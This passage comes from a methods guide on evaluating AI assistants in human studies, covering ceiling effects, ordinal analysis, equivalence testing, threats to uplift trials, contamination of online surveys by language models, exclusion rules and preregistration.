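A later paper, *The human-robot interaction scale database* (Saad, Roesler and colleagues, 2026), found that 889 of 1,464 papers from two robotics conferences between 2015 and 2021 used scales as outcome measures. Of these, 815 (92%) relied on custom scales, which the researchers had written themselves or adapted from an existing scale without validating the new version. A separate count of Likert scales in human-robot interaction papers from 2016 to 2020 found that 72.5% lacked proper development or validation.

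Saad and colleagues built a database of 53 scales to make better ones easier to find. Trained raters checked each scale's original paper against 13 questions, such as whether it defines the concept, lists the final items and reports a test of validity. Scores range from 15% to 100%. A widely used scale can still score low, as Godspeed does at 23% in George Mason University's *Scales by Category*. A high-scoring scale may also not suit a particular study. The top-rated trust scale includes an item on whether people knew that "the gripper would not drop the components", which doesn't apply to a calendar assistant. A scale also gets a point for an analysis that its developers ran but misinterpreted, so the score partly reflects how fully they reported their work.

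### What a ceiling does to the numbers

A good scale can still fail if most people give the highest answer. Suppose a scale for rating an assistant records every opinion above 7 as a 7. Someone whose true opinion is 8 would still answer 7 if the assistant got slightly worse.

| True mean | Share of answers at 7 | Observed mean | Observed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 4.94 | 1.38 |
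| 6 | 25% | 5.77 | 1.18 |
| 7 | 50% | 6.40 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 75% | 6.77 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 91% | 6.94 | 0.27 |

As opinion rises, equal steps in opinion produce smaller steps in the mean rating. A rise from 5 to 6 appears as 0.84 points, one from 6 to 7 as 0.63, and one from 8 to 9 as only 0.16. Rounding opinions to whole numbers, as a real questionnaire does, changes the first three means by only about 0.01.

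#### The lost difference

The ceiling lowers the mean by the average amount by which opinions exceed 7, counting everyone below 7 as zero. Let μ be the true mean, σ the true standard deviation, and z = (7 − μ)/σ the distance from the mean to the ceiling in standard deviations. For a normal distribution, the loss is

loss = σ[φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))]

where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z and Φ(z) is the share of people below it. With a true mean of 6, z is 0.667, and the loss is 1.5 × (0.319 − 0.667 × 0.252) = 0.23. With a true mean of 7, z is 0, and the loss is 1.5 × 0.399 = 0.60. The better assistant loses 0.37 points more than the worse one, so a true gain of 1 point looks like 0.63.

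#### The shrunken variance

The ceiling also reduces the spread of the answers. When the true mean is 7, half of the people have opinions above the ceiling and all answer 7. The ceiling doesn't change the other half's answers, so the average squared distance from 7 across everyone is half the original variance, 2.25/2 = 1.125. Subtracting the square of the drop in the mean, 0.598² = 0.358, gives a variance of 0.77 around the new mean, about a third of the original. A reader who sees a standard deviation of 0.88 might think that people largely agreed about the assistant, when the standard deviation of their true opinions was 1.5.

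A moderate ceiling shrinks both the difference between group means and the spread of scores, so Cohen's d falls less than the raw difference. The ceiling therefore distorts the estimated size of an improvement more than it reduces the chance of detecting one. When the true means are 6 and 7, d falls only from 0.67 to 0.60, and the number of people needed per group rises from about 37 to about 45. But when the true means are 8 and 9, d falls to 0.38 and almost 110 people are needed per group.

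#### The false interaction

An *interaction* means that the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, the newer assistant might help more with hard tasks than with easy ones. Suppose instead that it actually raises people's opinions by one point on both kinds of task.

| Task | Older assistant, true and observed | Newer assistant, true and observed | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5 → 4.94 | 6 → 5.77 | 0.84 |
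| Easy | 6 → 5.77 | 7 → 6.40 | 0.63 |

The ceiling alone produces the 0.21-point difference between the gains, which makes the newer assistant seem to offer a larger benefit on hard tasks. A study with separate groups for each cell would have an 80% chance of finding this false interaction significant with about 990 people per group, and larger studies are more likely to report it than smaller ones.

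A ceiling can also hide a real interaction. If the newer assistant raised opinions by 1.5 points on easy tasks, from 6 to 7.5, the observed gain would be 0.85, almost the same as the 0.84 gain on hard tasks. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods*, simulated ceilings and floors with several kinds of data. They found that standard tests sometimes reported interactions that did not exist, and missed real ones when the ceilings or floors were strong.

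### Why two high scores do not show equal alignment

Two assistants can both average close to 7 without being equally aligned. Suppose their true means are 8 and 9, and 40 people use each one. Without a ceiling, the study would have about 84% power to detect the difference. With the ceiling, it has less than 40%, so it will probably find no significant difference even though one assistant is clearly better in its users' opinion.

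Ceiling effects also occur in measures of behaviour. Two assistants that both get 20 easy drafts right might still differ widely on drafts with conflicting goals, and two models that refuse every crude request for dangerous information may respond very differently to a clever one.

Researchers can also wrongly blame a ceiling for a missing difference. Šimkovic and Träuble describe a dispute over a 2008 study by Schnall, in which people who had seen words about cleanliness judged moral transgressions less harshly. A replication found no such effect. Schnall replied that the replication's participants had given higher ratings overall, so a ceiling had hidden the difference. A critic simulated ratings with that ceiling and found that the replication still had 70% to 84% power to detect the original effect. Šimkovic and Träuble fitted two models of their own and also considered it highly unlikely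 that the ceiling had hidden the effect. Researchers who attribute a missing difference to a ceiling should similarly test whether the ceiling could have hidden it.

### Treating ratings as numbers

The calculations so far have treated the step from 5 to 6 as equal to the step from 6 to 7. Many statisticians object that ratings are *ordinal*, meaning that they have an order but the distances between them are unknown. Suppose everyone gives one assistant a 6, while half the users give another a 4 and half give it a 7. The first has the higher mean, 6 against 5.5. But if the step from 6 to 7 is three times as large as the others, a 7 should count as 9, and the second assistant has the higher mean, 6.5 against 6.

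Most researchers calculate means from ordinal ratings. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, examined articles from three leading psychology journals that mentioned "Likert". Every article that analysed ordinal data treated them as ordinary numbers. In human-computer interaction, Robertson (2011), in *Stats*, reported that 45% of papers from one year of the CHI conference had Likert-type data, and only 8% used tests based on ranks.

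#### The case for ordinal models

An ordinal model assumes that each person's opinion lies on a continuous hidden scale, which thresholds divide into the response options. Seven options require six thresholds, and the model estimates their spacing from the data. In an *ordered probit* model, opinions follow a normal distribution, and the probability of answering 5 is the area under the curve between the fourth and fifth thresholds. The difference between two assistants is the distance between their averages on the hidden scale.

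Liddell and Kruschke show that treating ordinal data as numbers can produce false alarms, missed effects and even reversed differences. For example, suppose true opinions of two assistants both average 6 but vary more for the second, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. If the scale has a ceiling of 7, so that higher opinions are recorded as 7, the observed means are 5.92 and 5.60 even though the true means are equal. If the second assistant's true mean were 6.2, its observed mean would be 5.74, so the better assistant would still appear worse. An ordinal model can correct this only if the analyst lets the spread differ between the assistants, and many programs assume equal spread by default.

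Ordinal models may also need less data. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, fitted ordered probit models to existing human ratings of computer-generated text and used them to simulate new experiments. An ordinal model with 50 texts had about as much power as an ordinary linear model with 100. The advantage was greatest when differences were small and ratings varied widely. But the simulation favoured the ordinal model because the ratings were generated by the same kind of model, and real ratings may not fit any model so closely.

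#### The case that ordinary tests are robust

Defenders of ordinary tests reply that these problems are rare in practice. Šimkovic and Träuble review simulations in which two groups gave ratings on a limited set of values. Tests that should produce 5% false positives produced between 2% and 5.5%. When Šimkovic and Träuble simulated data from an ordinal model, the t-test detected differences about as often as a rank-based test. *A Comparison of Parametric and Non-Parametric Methods Applied to a Likert Scale* found that the two kinds of test also led to practically the same conclusions on data from a real survey. The paper suggests this may be because the survey was large and the distributions being compared had similar shapes.

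Averaging several items helps further, because the average can take many more values than a single answer and its steps are more even. For this reason, Schrum and colleagues accept t-tests on full Likert scales but advise against them for single items. Šimkovic and Träuble quote researchers who had worked with large datasets for years and never found a treatment that changed the spread of scores while leaving the means exactly equal. The false alarm in the example above may therefore be unusual, but the reversal can also occur when the means differ.

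Researchers often use rank-based tests, such as the Mann-Whitney test, as a compromise. These tests use only the order of the answers, so researchers do not have to assume that the steps between scale points are equal. But they do not estimate the size of a difference on the underlying scale, and they do not recover differences lost to a ceiling effect.

The robustness argument is convincing when researchers ask only whether two groups differ, have a reasonable number of participants, and see few answers at either end of the scale. The scheduling team can then use a t-test on its 13-item scale without much worry. The argument is much weaker for single items near the ceiling, for interactions, and for claims about the size of a difference, because a low rate of false positives between identical groups doesn't show whether a measured gain of 0.63 is really a gain of 1.

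### Preventing a ceiling

A ceiling is easiest to deal with before the study. In a *pilot*, a few people try the task and the questions, and the team counts how many give the top answer. Health researchers often call it a ceiling effect if more than 15% of people get the highest possible score, a rule that *A Thai version of the Michigan hand questionnaire (Thai MHQ)* applies. The rule is cautious, since a 15% share lowers the mean by only 0.12 points in the normal example. The original scheduling study exceeded 15% for both assistants. Two of the twelve people gave the older one a 7, and five gave the newer one a 7.

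A pilot takes time and uses up participants, who should not take part again in the main study. It can also miss a ceiling effect. If 25% of people would give the top answer, a pilot with 20 people has a 23% chance of finding three or fewer of them, which is within the 15% limit. When a pilot does find a ceiling effect, adding response options rarely helps, because someone who "strongly agrees" will still choose the last one. A more demanding top label may help more, but a team that changes a validated scale can no longer rely on its validation.

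Harder tasks are a better solution if both assistants perform almost perfectly. The team could give participants conflicting goals, such as keeping Friday afternoon free while meeting a client who is available only then. If most real planning is easy, however, a large difference on hard tasks is weak evidence of a difference in an ordinary week, so the team should include both easy and hard tasks and report the results separately. Tasks that are too hard create the opposite problem, a *floor effect*, in which both assistants get the lowest score.

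Some participants, such as participant 6 in the original study, give high ratings whatever the task. *Asking for a direct comparison*, such as "Which assistant's drafts matched your goals better?", lets them express a preference anyway. If 40 people choose, a split of at least 27 to 13 is significant at the 5% level. But each person has to see both assistants, which risks carryover. The comparison also doesn't measure how good either assistant is, since people can prefer the better of two bad ones, and a simple choice doesn't show how strong the preference is.

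### Analysing ratings near the ceiling

The team should plot how many people gave each answer before comparing averages. *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) illustrates why with invented data on how often 100 marines and 100 college students say they feel sad.

| Group | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines | 40 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
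| Students | 5 | 12 | 19 | 44 | 20 |

When responses are scored from 1 to 5, the marines average 2.75 and the students 3.62, so the students seem sadder. Yet more marines than students are always sad. Neither a t-test nor a rank-based test would show this, because both reduce each group to a typical value. Schnuerch and colleagues recommend first checking for *stochastic dominance*, which means that one group's share of responses at or above each point on the scale is at least as large as the other's, because a single average describes the difference fairly only when this holds.

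Plotting the distribution of ratings matters for alignment because the lowest ratings may be the important ones. An assistant that delights most users but badly misunderstands a few can have a higher average rating than one that satisfies everybody. A plot requires little except space in the paper, although with only twelve participants its shape depends heavily on chance.

If many answers are at the top of the scale, a *censored* model can estimate how scores would be distributed without the ceiling. The best known, the Tobit model, treats a 7 as "7 or more" and uses the answers below the ceiling to estimate the full distribution. With enough data from the earlier example, it would recover the true means of 6 and 7 from the observed means of 5.77 and 6.40. It suits nearly continuous scores, such as the average of 13 items, but an ordinal model is better for single items. Bürkner and Vuorre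 (2019) provide a tutorial on fitting ordinal models in R, a free statistics program.

Both models require expertise and additional assumptions. A Tobit model assumes that the hidden opinions follow a normal distribution, which nobody can check above the ceiling. If 90% of people answer 7, the estimate depends almost entirely on that assumption. The results are also harder to explain, since readers understand "half a point higher" more easily than a shift on a hidden scale. Neither model can fully make up for the lost information. In the best cases Šimkovic and Träuble found, the estimated difference stayed correct as the ceiling became stronger, but its interval grew wider. That is still preferable to ordinary analyses of the same data, some of which produced narrower intervals around a wrong estimate as the ceiling became stronger.

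### Testing a claim of no difference

Researchers sometimes want to show that two systems are equally good, for example that a cheaper assistant serves people as well as an expensive one. They can do this with an *equivalence test* if they first decide the largest difference that would not matter in practice. A non-significant t-test cannot support this claim.

The usual method is to run two one-sided tests. Suppose the scheduling team sets its margin at half a point. One test checks whether the data rule out a difference of −0.5 or lower, and the other checks whether they rule out +0.5 or higher. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the team may call the assistants equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.5 and +0.5.

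If the observed difference is 0.10 points and the differences have the same spread as in the original study, the 90% interval for 12 people who try both assistants runs from −0.45 to 0.65. The difference is not significant, but the data are compatible with an advantage large enough to matter. With 40 people, the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.38, and the team can claim equivalence.

The main drawback is the number of participants required. If the assistants are equal, the team needs about 40 people for 80% power with a margin of half a point, and about 154 with a margin of a quarter of a point. The team also needs to justify the margin independently of the results, because any two systems would count as equivalent if the margin were wide enough.

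An equivalence test does not solve the ceiling problem and can make it worse. In the earlier example of two assistants with true means of 8 and 9 and 40 users each, the observed means would be about 6.77 and 6.94, with a 90% interval for the difference from 0.00 to 0.32. Because the interval lies within half a point of zero, the test would declare the assistants equivalent although opinions differ by a full point. In simulations by Šimkovic and Träuble, strong ceilings likewise led equivalence tests to support "no difference" between groups that did differ.

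The team can guard against this by adding a third assistant that it deliberately makes slightly worse, for instance by having it ignore one goal in every ten drafts. This requires another condition and more participants. If the ratings don't separate the impaired assistant from the other two, the scale cannot detect a difference of that size, and the team has no grounds for calling the other two equally aligned.

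## Keeping the comparison valid while the study runs

The scheduling team now has a claim, a measure, enough participants and a way to hide which assistant is which, but the comparison can still become invalid during data collection. The newer assistant's developer may update it halfway through, participants may quit or use another AI for help, and some online participants may have a language model fill in the questionnaire.

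Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners of uplift studies in July and August 2025 and heard about many such problems. Of the 16 studies discussed, 15 were randomized trials with a control group, and the median number of participants across all 16 was 110. Researchers did not expect to publish three of the studies, for security or commercial reasons, so some of these experiences do not appear in any paper.

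| Challenge | Remedies the practitioners proposed |
|---|---|
| The model changes during the study | Fixed model versions with clear identifiers |
| Control participants use AI, or learn from people who have it | Monitoring, restricted laptops, blocked websites, separate schedules, an amnesty afterwards |
| Skill with AI varies | Screening, training, balancing the groups by experience, adjusting for skill in the analysis |
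| Participants know they have AI | Blinded assessors and analysts |
| The right control condition is unclear | Shared conventions, and a description of the tools that AI replaces |
| Tasks cover only some ways of doing the work | Shared task libraries, several measures per task |
| Suitable participants are scarce | Studies of products that companies release in phases |
| The study does not match the decision it should inform | Consulting decision-makers about the tasks before launch |
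| Reports leave out important details | Fuller details for selected readers |
| Results age as models and users change | Access to old model versions for later comparisons |

Only 16 of the 53 experts invited took part. Most worked at American institutions, and only one worked at an AI company. The interviews are good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it does or of which remedy works best.

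### When the model changes

One interviewee noticed that a publicly available model had started to refuse more requests after an update, and the team could no longer use the earlier version. A study that runs for three months may therefore test several versions of a model under the same name.

Suppose the older scheduling assistant breaks a goal in 20% of its drafts. The newer one does so in 10% until an update halfway through the study, and in 20% afterwards. The team would report an average advantage of 5 percentage points, even though the newer assistant was 10 points better before the update and no better after it.

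An update that reaches everyone at once does not necessarily make the comparison unfair, but the study then measures the effect of using a changing system over the study period. The team should run both conditions at the same time throughout the study. If it tested the older assistant in spring and the newer one in summer, an update or a busy season at work would affect only one condition.

Researchers can often request a dated model version, though its safety filters or hidden instructions may still change. To detect such changes, the team could send both assistants the same few requests every morning and look for a sudden shift in the replies. Each request should be sent several times, because replies vary even when nothing has changed. For its main claim, the team can more simply generate all the first drafts on one day, since participants write down their goals at the start. This would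 not work for a study of long conversations, where each reply depends on what the user has just typed.

### When the control group uses AI

Participants in an uplift study's control group can open a chatbot in another tab, whereas patients in a drug trial's control group can rarely get the drug. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant. Participants worked online, so those without the assistant could easily have opened a chatbot of their own.

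The control group had a considerable incentive to cheat, since the best performers could earn more than 15 times the local hourly minimum wage for about 20 minutes' work. Paskov and colleagues point out that rewards make people try as hard as they would in real life, but also give the control group a reason to cheat.

Contamination of this kind usually makes the effect of AI look smaller. If AI helps everyone equally,

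observed difference = true effect × (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the control group)

If everyone in the AI group and 10% of the control group used AI, a study would find 90% of the true effect. Cruces and colleagues found a gain of 1.24 standard deviations among less educated participants. If 10% of the less educated control group had secretly used AI tools as helpful as the study's, the true gain would be about 1.38. This bias is especially worrying in safety research, because a finding of little uplift can reassure people even though it arose because both groups had AI.

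Removing control participants who secretly use AI can make the bias worse, although some practitioners propose it. Suppose AI adds 10 points to anyone's score, and in each group of 100 people, 80 would score 60 without help and 20 would score 40. The AI group averages 66, and a control group that didn't use AI would average 56. If the 20 weaker control participants secretly use AI, the control average rises to 58 and the measured effect falls to 8. If the team then removes those 20 people, the control average rises to 60 and the measured effect falls to 6, because only the stronger control participants remain.

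The main analysis should instead keep all participants in the condition they were randomly assigned to, whatever they actually did (an *intention-to-treat* analysis). In this example, it gives an effect of 8. Dividing by the difference in AI use between conditions (100% minus 20%) recovers the true effect of 10. This correction requires a good estimate of how many people cheated. An amnesty helps because participants are more likely to admit afterwards that they used AI if they know they will be paid either way.

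### When one group is better at using AI

Someone new to chatbots may gain little from one in an hour but a great deal after six months of practice. Random assignment balances skill with AI between groups on average, but not in every study. Suppose the team randomly splits 40 participants, 12 of whom use AI daily, into two groups of 20. There is a 30% chance that one group will get at least eight of the daily users. If daily users score 15 points higher than the others, an eight-to-four split creates a false difference of 3 points between the groups' average scores.

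*Stratified randomization* prevents this. The team asks participants about their AI experience, then randomly assigns six of the daily users and 14 of the others to each group. It should ask before anyone uses an assistant, because a bad session could lower people's opinion of their own skill.

Training everyone beforehand also reduces the differences, but the result then describes trained users. Whether that is desirable depends on the research question. One of the practitioners complained that studies often confuse how much AI helps people now with how much it would help them after several years of practice.

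### METR's follow-up trial

Participants can also bias a comparison by choosing which tasks to submit. In August 2025, METR began a follow-up to the trial in which experienced developers had worked more slowly with AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., February 2026) reported that the follow-up's results were unreliable.

The 57 developers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own open-source projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI use. A negative number in the table means that tasks took less time with AI.

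| Developers | Number | Estimated change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning from the first trial | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero, but METR thought the real time savings were probably larger. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

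Random assignment could not correct for this, because it applied only to the tasks that developers submitted. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three, so it saves 21.5% overall. If the developer holds back those three, the measured saving will be only 5%.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were not allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the slowest tasks, the remaining ones make work without AI look faster than it is. Time had also become difficult to record, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and some ran several agents at once. A developer who logs the full hour an agent runs will overstate how long the task took.

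METR's argument about the direction of the bias is plausible, but it depends on developers' expectations. Developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to save the most time, but nobody timed those tasks, and in the first trial developers had badly misjudged how AI affected their speed. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speed-up. Its *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless describes the data as suggesting material acceleration, a conclusion based more on METR's conversations with developers than on the two estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, starts from an overall speed-up of 6% and raises it to about 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions deliberately chosen to give a high estimate.

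METR considered several new designs. Paying more for shorter, more intensive experiments might persuade people to give up AI for a while. Assigning each developer to work either always with AI or always without it would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the study would have less statistical power.

METR later tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all had eight hours to make the same program run faster and were randomly assigned to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants could not choose their tasks and had little reason to refuse. However, the pilot measures the newer model's advantage over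 the older one on a single task, not how much either helps compared with no AI.

### When people drop out

Dropouts bias a comparison most when the condition causes them to leave. Suppose 20 people use each of two scheduling assistants. Everyone who uses the newer one stays, and they rate it 5.5 on average. The older one frustrates five of its users so much that they leave before the questionnaire. Those five would have rated it 3, while the 15 who stay rate it 5.5 on average. The team would find no difference, although the newer assistant would have scored 0.63 points higher if everyone had stayed.

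Dropout can bias the comparison even when the rates are equal, because one assistant may lose the most demanding users while the other loses the busiest users. The team should record when and why people leave, and ask them for a final rating.

It can also calculate how much the missing answers could matter. The newer assistant would be ahead by 1.13 points if the five people had all given the lowest rating, 1, and behind by 0.38 if they had all given a 7. This range requires no assumption about why people left, but it is often too wide to settle the question. Phoning a few of the people who left would narrow it more than any statistical adjustment.

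### When a language model answers for the participant

Measured rates of AI use in online studies range from below 1% to above 80%, partly because researchers count different things. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between people who use AI to help with some of their answers and AI agents that complete entire surveys.

Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, tracked copying and pasting, which can indicate either a person using AI to answer or an AI agent completing the survey. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for people who copied survey questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who admitted to using AI. Two other studies looked for agents. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered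 5,200 respondents, and *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used tests that its researchers had tried on three agents and on people they had verified in person.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rilla and colleagues, pilot on Prolific | Copied or pasted on a page with an open question | 45% |
| Rilla and colleagues, main study with safeguards | Tried to copy or paste | 4.7% |
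| Xu and Malkin, Prolific | Suspected AI help | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin, Amazon Mechanical Turk | Suspected AI help | 83.7% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Suspected agents | 11–16% on Mechanical Turk, at most 1% elsewhere |
| *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* | Failed tests for agents | 6–41% across seven platforms |

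Mechanical Turk does badly in both studies that name it, and researchers have little reason to use it for written answers. The rates of AI use on other platforms are less certain. Xu and Malkin's 8% is four people out of 50, with a confidence interval of 2% to 19%, and they could not independently confirm who had used AI.

The low rates for agents come from a study funded by Prolific, a recruitment platform. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study's detection tool made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people, but outside researchers cannot test the tool. The answers it flagged were mostly poor and looked like the work of older, scripted bots. The other study's higher rates probably count some people as agents, because 2.4% of the verified humans also failed its tests, and careless participants at home may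 fail more often than people under supervision.

#### How AI-written answers change a result

If a language model writes a share p of the answers in each group, and those answers do not depend on the condition, the observed difference shrinks to 1 − p times the real one. The required sample grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p)². A study that needed 64 people per group would need 76 if p is 8%, and about 2,400 if p is 83.7%. If the model's answers do depend on the condition, they can also create a difference that does not exist among people.

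The problem is worse in alignment research, where participants often judge the output of language models. A participant who asks a chatbot which of two replies is better adds the chatbot's preference to data that should represent human preferences. In Xu and Malkin's survey about drones, suspected AI users differed from other participants on six of nine multiple-choice questions, and were more comfortable with drones filming them in private spaces. Careless clicking could also explain these differences, since only 67% of suspected AI users passed a simple comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others.

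#### What researchers can do about it

Asking participants not to use AI takes almost no effort. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, suspected use fell from four people out of 50 to none, a difference that could easily be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well. At least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Xu and Malkin therefore recommend recording paste events without blocking them, asking at the end whether people used AI, and including a simple open question, such as what shape a red ball is. Most people answered "round" or "circle", while most suspected AI answers mentioned a sphere.

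Very fast completion is not a reliable sign of AI use. Suspected AI users took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for the others, though this difference was not significant.

No single check is enough to detect AI agents taking a survey. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine agents complete the same survey 40 times each. Hidden instructions caught only the agents that ran on free software, and records of pasting caught only two commercial ones. Written answers separated agents from people best. The free agents cost only electricity to run, so today's low rates of agent responses may not last.

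Strict checks also flag real people. If 1% of 1,000 participants are agents, a test that detects every agent but wrongly flags 2.4% of people will flag ten agents and 24 people. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, researchers who suspected bots in their own Prolific data accept that their evidence, including patterns in response times, could not prove that bots were present. The safest option for a small study is to watch participants work, in a laboratory or on a video call. This costs more and reintroduces the experimenter's influence, but *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* rates supervised studies as lower risk and studies that involve a lot of writing as the highest risk.

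### Deciding whom to exclude

Researchers who face any of the problems above are tempted to remove a participant. Suppose five people rate the newer assistant 7, 6, 6, 5 and 1, an average of 5.0, while the older assistant averages 5.4. The team notices that the person who gave the 1 finished quickly, and removes them. The newer assistant's average rises to 6.0, putting the newer assistant 0.6 points ahead instead of 0.4 behind.

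Removing one person from a group of n shifts the mean by the distance between that person's score and the old mean, divided by n − 1. In this group of five, the shift is 4/4 = 1 point. In a group of 50 with the same mean, removing the same score would shift it by 4/49, or about 0.08 points. The person may have been careless, but the team checked how fast they had worked only after seeing their rating.

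The team should write its exclusion rules before collecting data and make them specific enough to leave no room for judgement, such as "finished the 20 trials in under four minutes" or "failed both attention checks". Someone who can't see the ratings or the conditions should apply these rules. If something unforeseen happens, such as a fire alarm during a session, the same person can decide whether to exclude the data without knowing which assistant that would favour.

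An exclusion rule can meet both requirements and still bias the result if the condition affects who is excluded. The first experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* gave some people AI for 12 fraction problems and then tested everyone without it. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 problems. People with AI could easily copy three answers, so the two criteria removed 6 of 191 people from the AI group but 43 of 163 from the control group. The control group lost many of its weakest members, which made the AI group look worse by comparison.

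The remaining participants solved 57% of the test problems in the AI group and 74% in the control group, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. If the excluded people would all have scored zero, both groups would have averaged about 55%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the result depended on the exclusions.

The researchers recognised the problem, and in their second experiment they based the exclusion rule on a short pretest that everyone took without AI. This excluded similar shares of both groups (11.7% and 12.9%). The AI group still did worse, but by only 0.20 standard deviations. The researchers also changed other details, including what the control group saw on screen, so the new exclusion rule may not fully explain the smaller gap.

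Researchers should report how many people they excluded from each condition and why, and give the main result with and without those people. If the two results agree, readers need not worry much about the exclusion rule. If an advantage appears only after the exclusions, researchers should say so in the abstract. The result with everyone included may be distorted by bots and people who never read the instructions, but nobody can have chosen exclusions to produce it.

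## Registering, reporting and repeating a study

The scheduling team fixed its exclusion rules before it collected data, but readers can give it credit for this only if they can check what the team planned, what it did and what it left out. Psychologists learned how important such checks are when they tried to repeat one another's experiments.

### What the replication crisis changed

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, published replications of 100 studies from three psychology journals. Ninety-seven percent of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, compared with only 36% of the replications. *Crisis Ahead?* (Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara, 2022), a review of replicability in human-robot interaction, instead counts 39 of the 100 replications as successful, which is the number of effects the replication teams themselves judged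 to have replicated.

Neither figure measures the share of psychology findings that are true. A replication with p = 0.06 counts as a failure under the first criterion, even if its estimate is close to the original. Effect sizes are more informative, and in the replications they averaged about half the original values. Larger projects published in 2026 found much the same across the social and behavioural sciences. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, about half of the claims replicated, and the replication effects were typically less than half the size of the originals.

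Leichtmann and colleagues trace psychology's replication crisis to causes including small samples, untested measures, weak theory and journals that preferred positive results. Many psychology journals responded by encouraging or requiring researchers to register their plans and share their data. *Increasing Sample Sizes in Psychology over Time* found that the median sample size in six journals also rose, from 40 in 1995 to 122.5 in 2019.

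### How flexible analysis produces false positives

Suppose the two scheduling assistants are equally good, and the team compares them on ten independent measures at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that all ten find nothing is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, so the team has a 40% chance of at least one false positive. For k independent tests at level α, the formula is

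chance of at least one false positive = 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

If there are no real effects and each test uses a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% with five independent tests, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. Ratings from the same people are rarely independent, which lowers the risk somewhat. If every pair of ten measures correlates at 0.5, the chance is about 29%.

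The team can correct for this by testing each measure at 0.05/10 = 0.005, which brings the overall chance back to about 5%. But readers can only ask for a correction if they know about all ten tests. If the team reports only the one significant measure, its paper will look like a study with a single clear result. Researchers call this *p-hacking*, which covers any undisclosed searching through analyses until one is significant.

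A team can also search for a significant result in less obvious ways. If it tests its results after every eighth participant, up to 40, and stops as soon as it finds a significant difference, its false positive rate is about 14%. The team also has to make choices about the analysis, such as which outcome to use, whom to exclude and how to handle missing answers. Five choices with two options each allow 32 different analyses. Even if the team runs only one of them, its p-value is too low when different data would have led it to choose another.

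A related practice is *HARKing*, or hypothesizing after the results are known. Leichtmann and colleagues give the example of a researcher who finds no overall effect, tries many subgroups, and then reports a "novel finding" that holds only for men over 52 living in Upper Austria. They add that researchers seldom think of such practices as cheating. A researcher who hoped for an effect can easily find a good reason to drop the measure that failed to show it.

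### What registration and open data prevent

Preregistration makes such choices visible. Before collecting data, the team posts its hypothesis, main outcome, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis plan in a public registry that records the date. If the paper then reports a different main outcome, anyone can see the change.

A preregistered team may change its plan if it reports the change. Salehzadeh Niksirat, Goswami and colleagues, in *Changes in Research Ethics, Openness, and Transparency in Empirical Studies*, compared papers from two years of the CHI conference. They had preregistered a statistical test, then found that it was unreliable for proportions close to 0% or 100%, which were common in their data. They used a better method and listed the change among their deviations from the plan.

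Preregistration offers little protection if the plan is vague, and it works only if somebody compares the plan with the paper. *Preregistration in practice* compared psychology studies with and without preregistration and found that the preregistered ones more often included a power analysis and typically had larger samples. It found no robust evidence that preregistration prevents p-hacking or HARKing. Preregistration may not have caused the differences it did find, because researchers choose whether to preregister, and careful researchers may do so more often.

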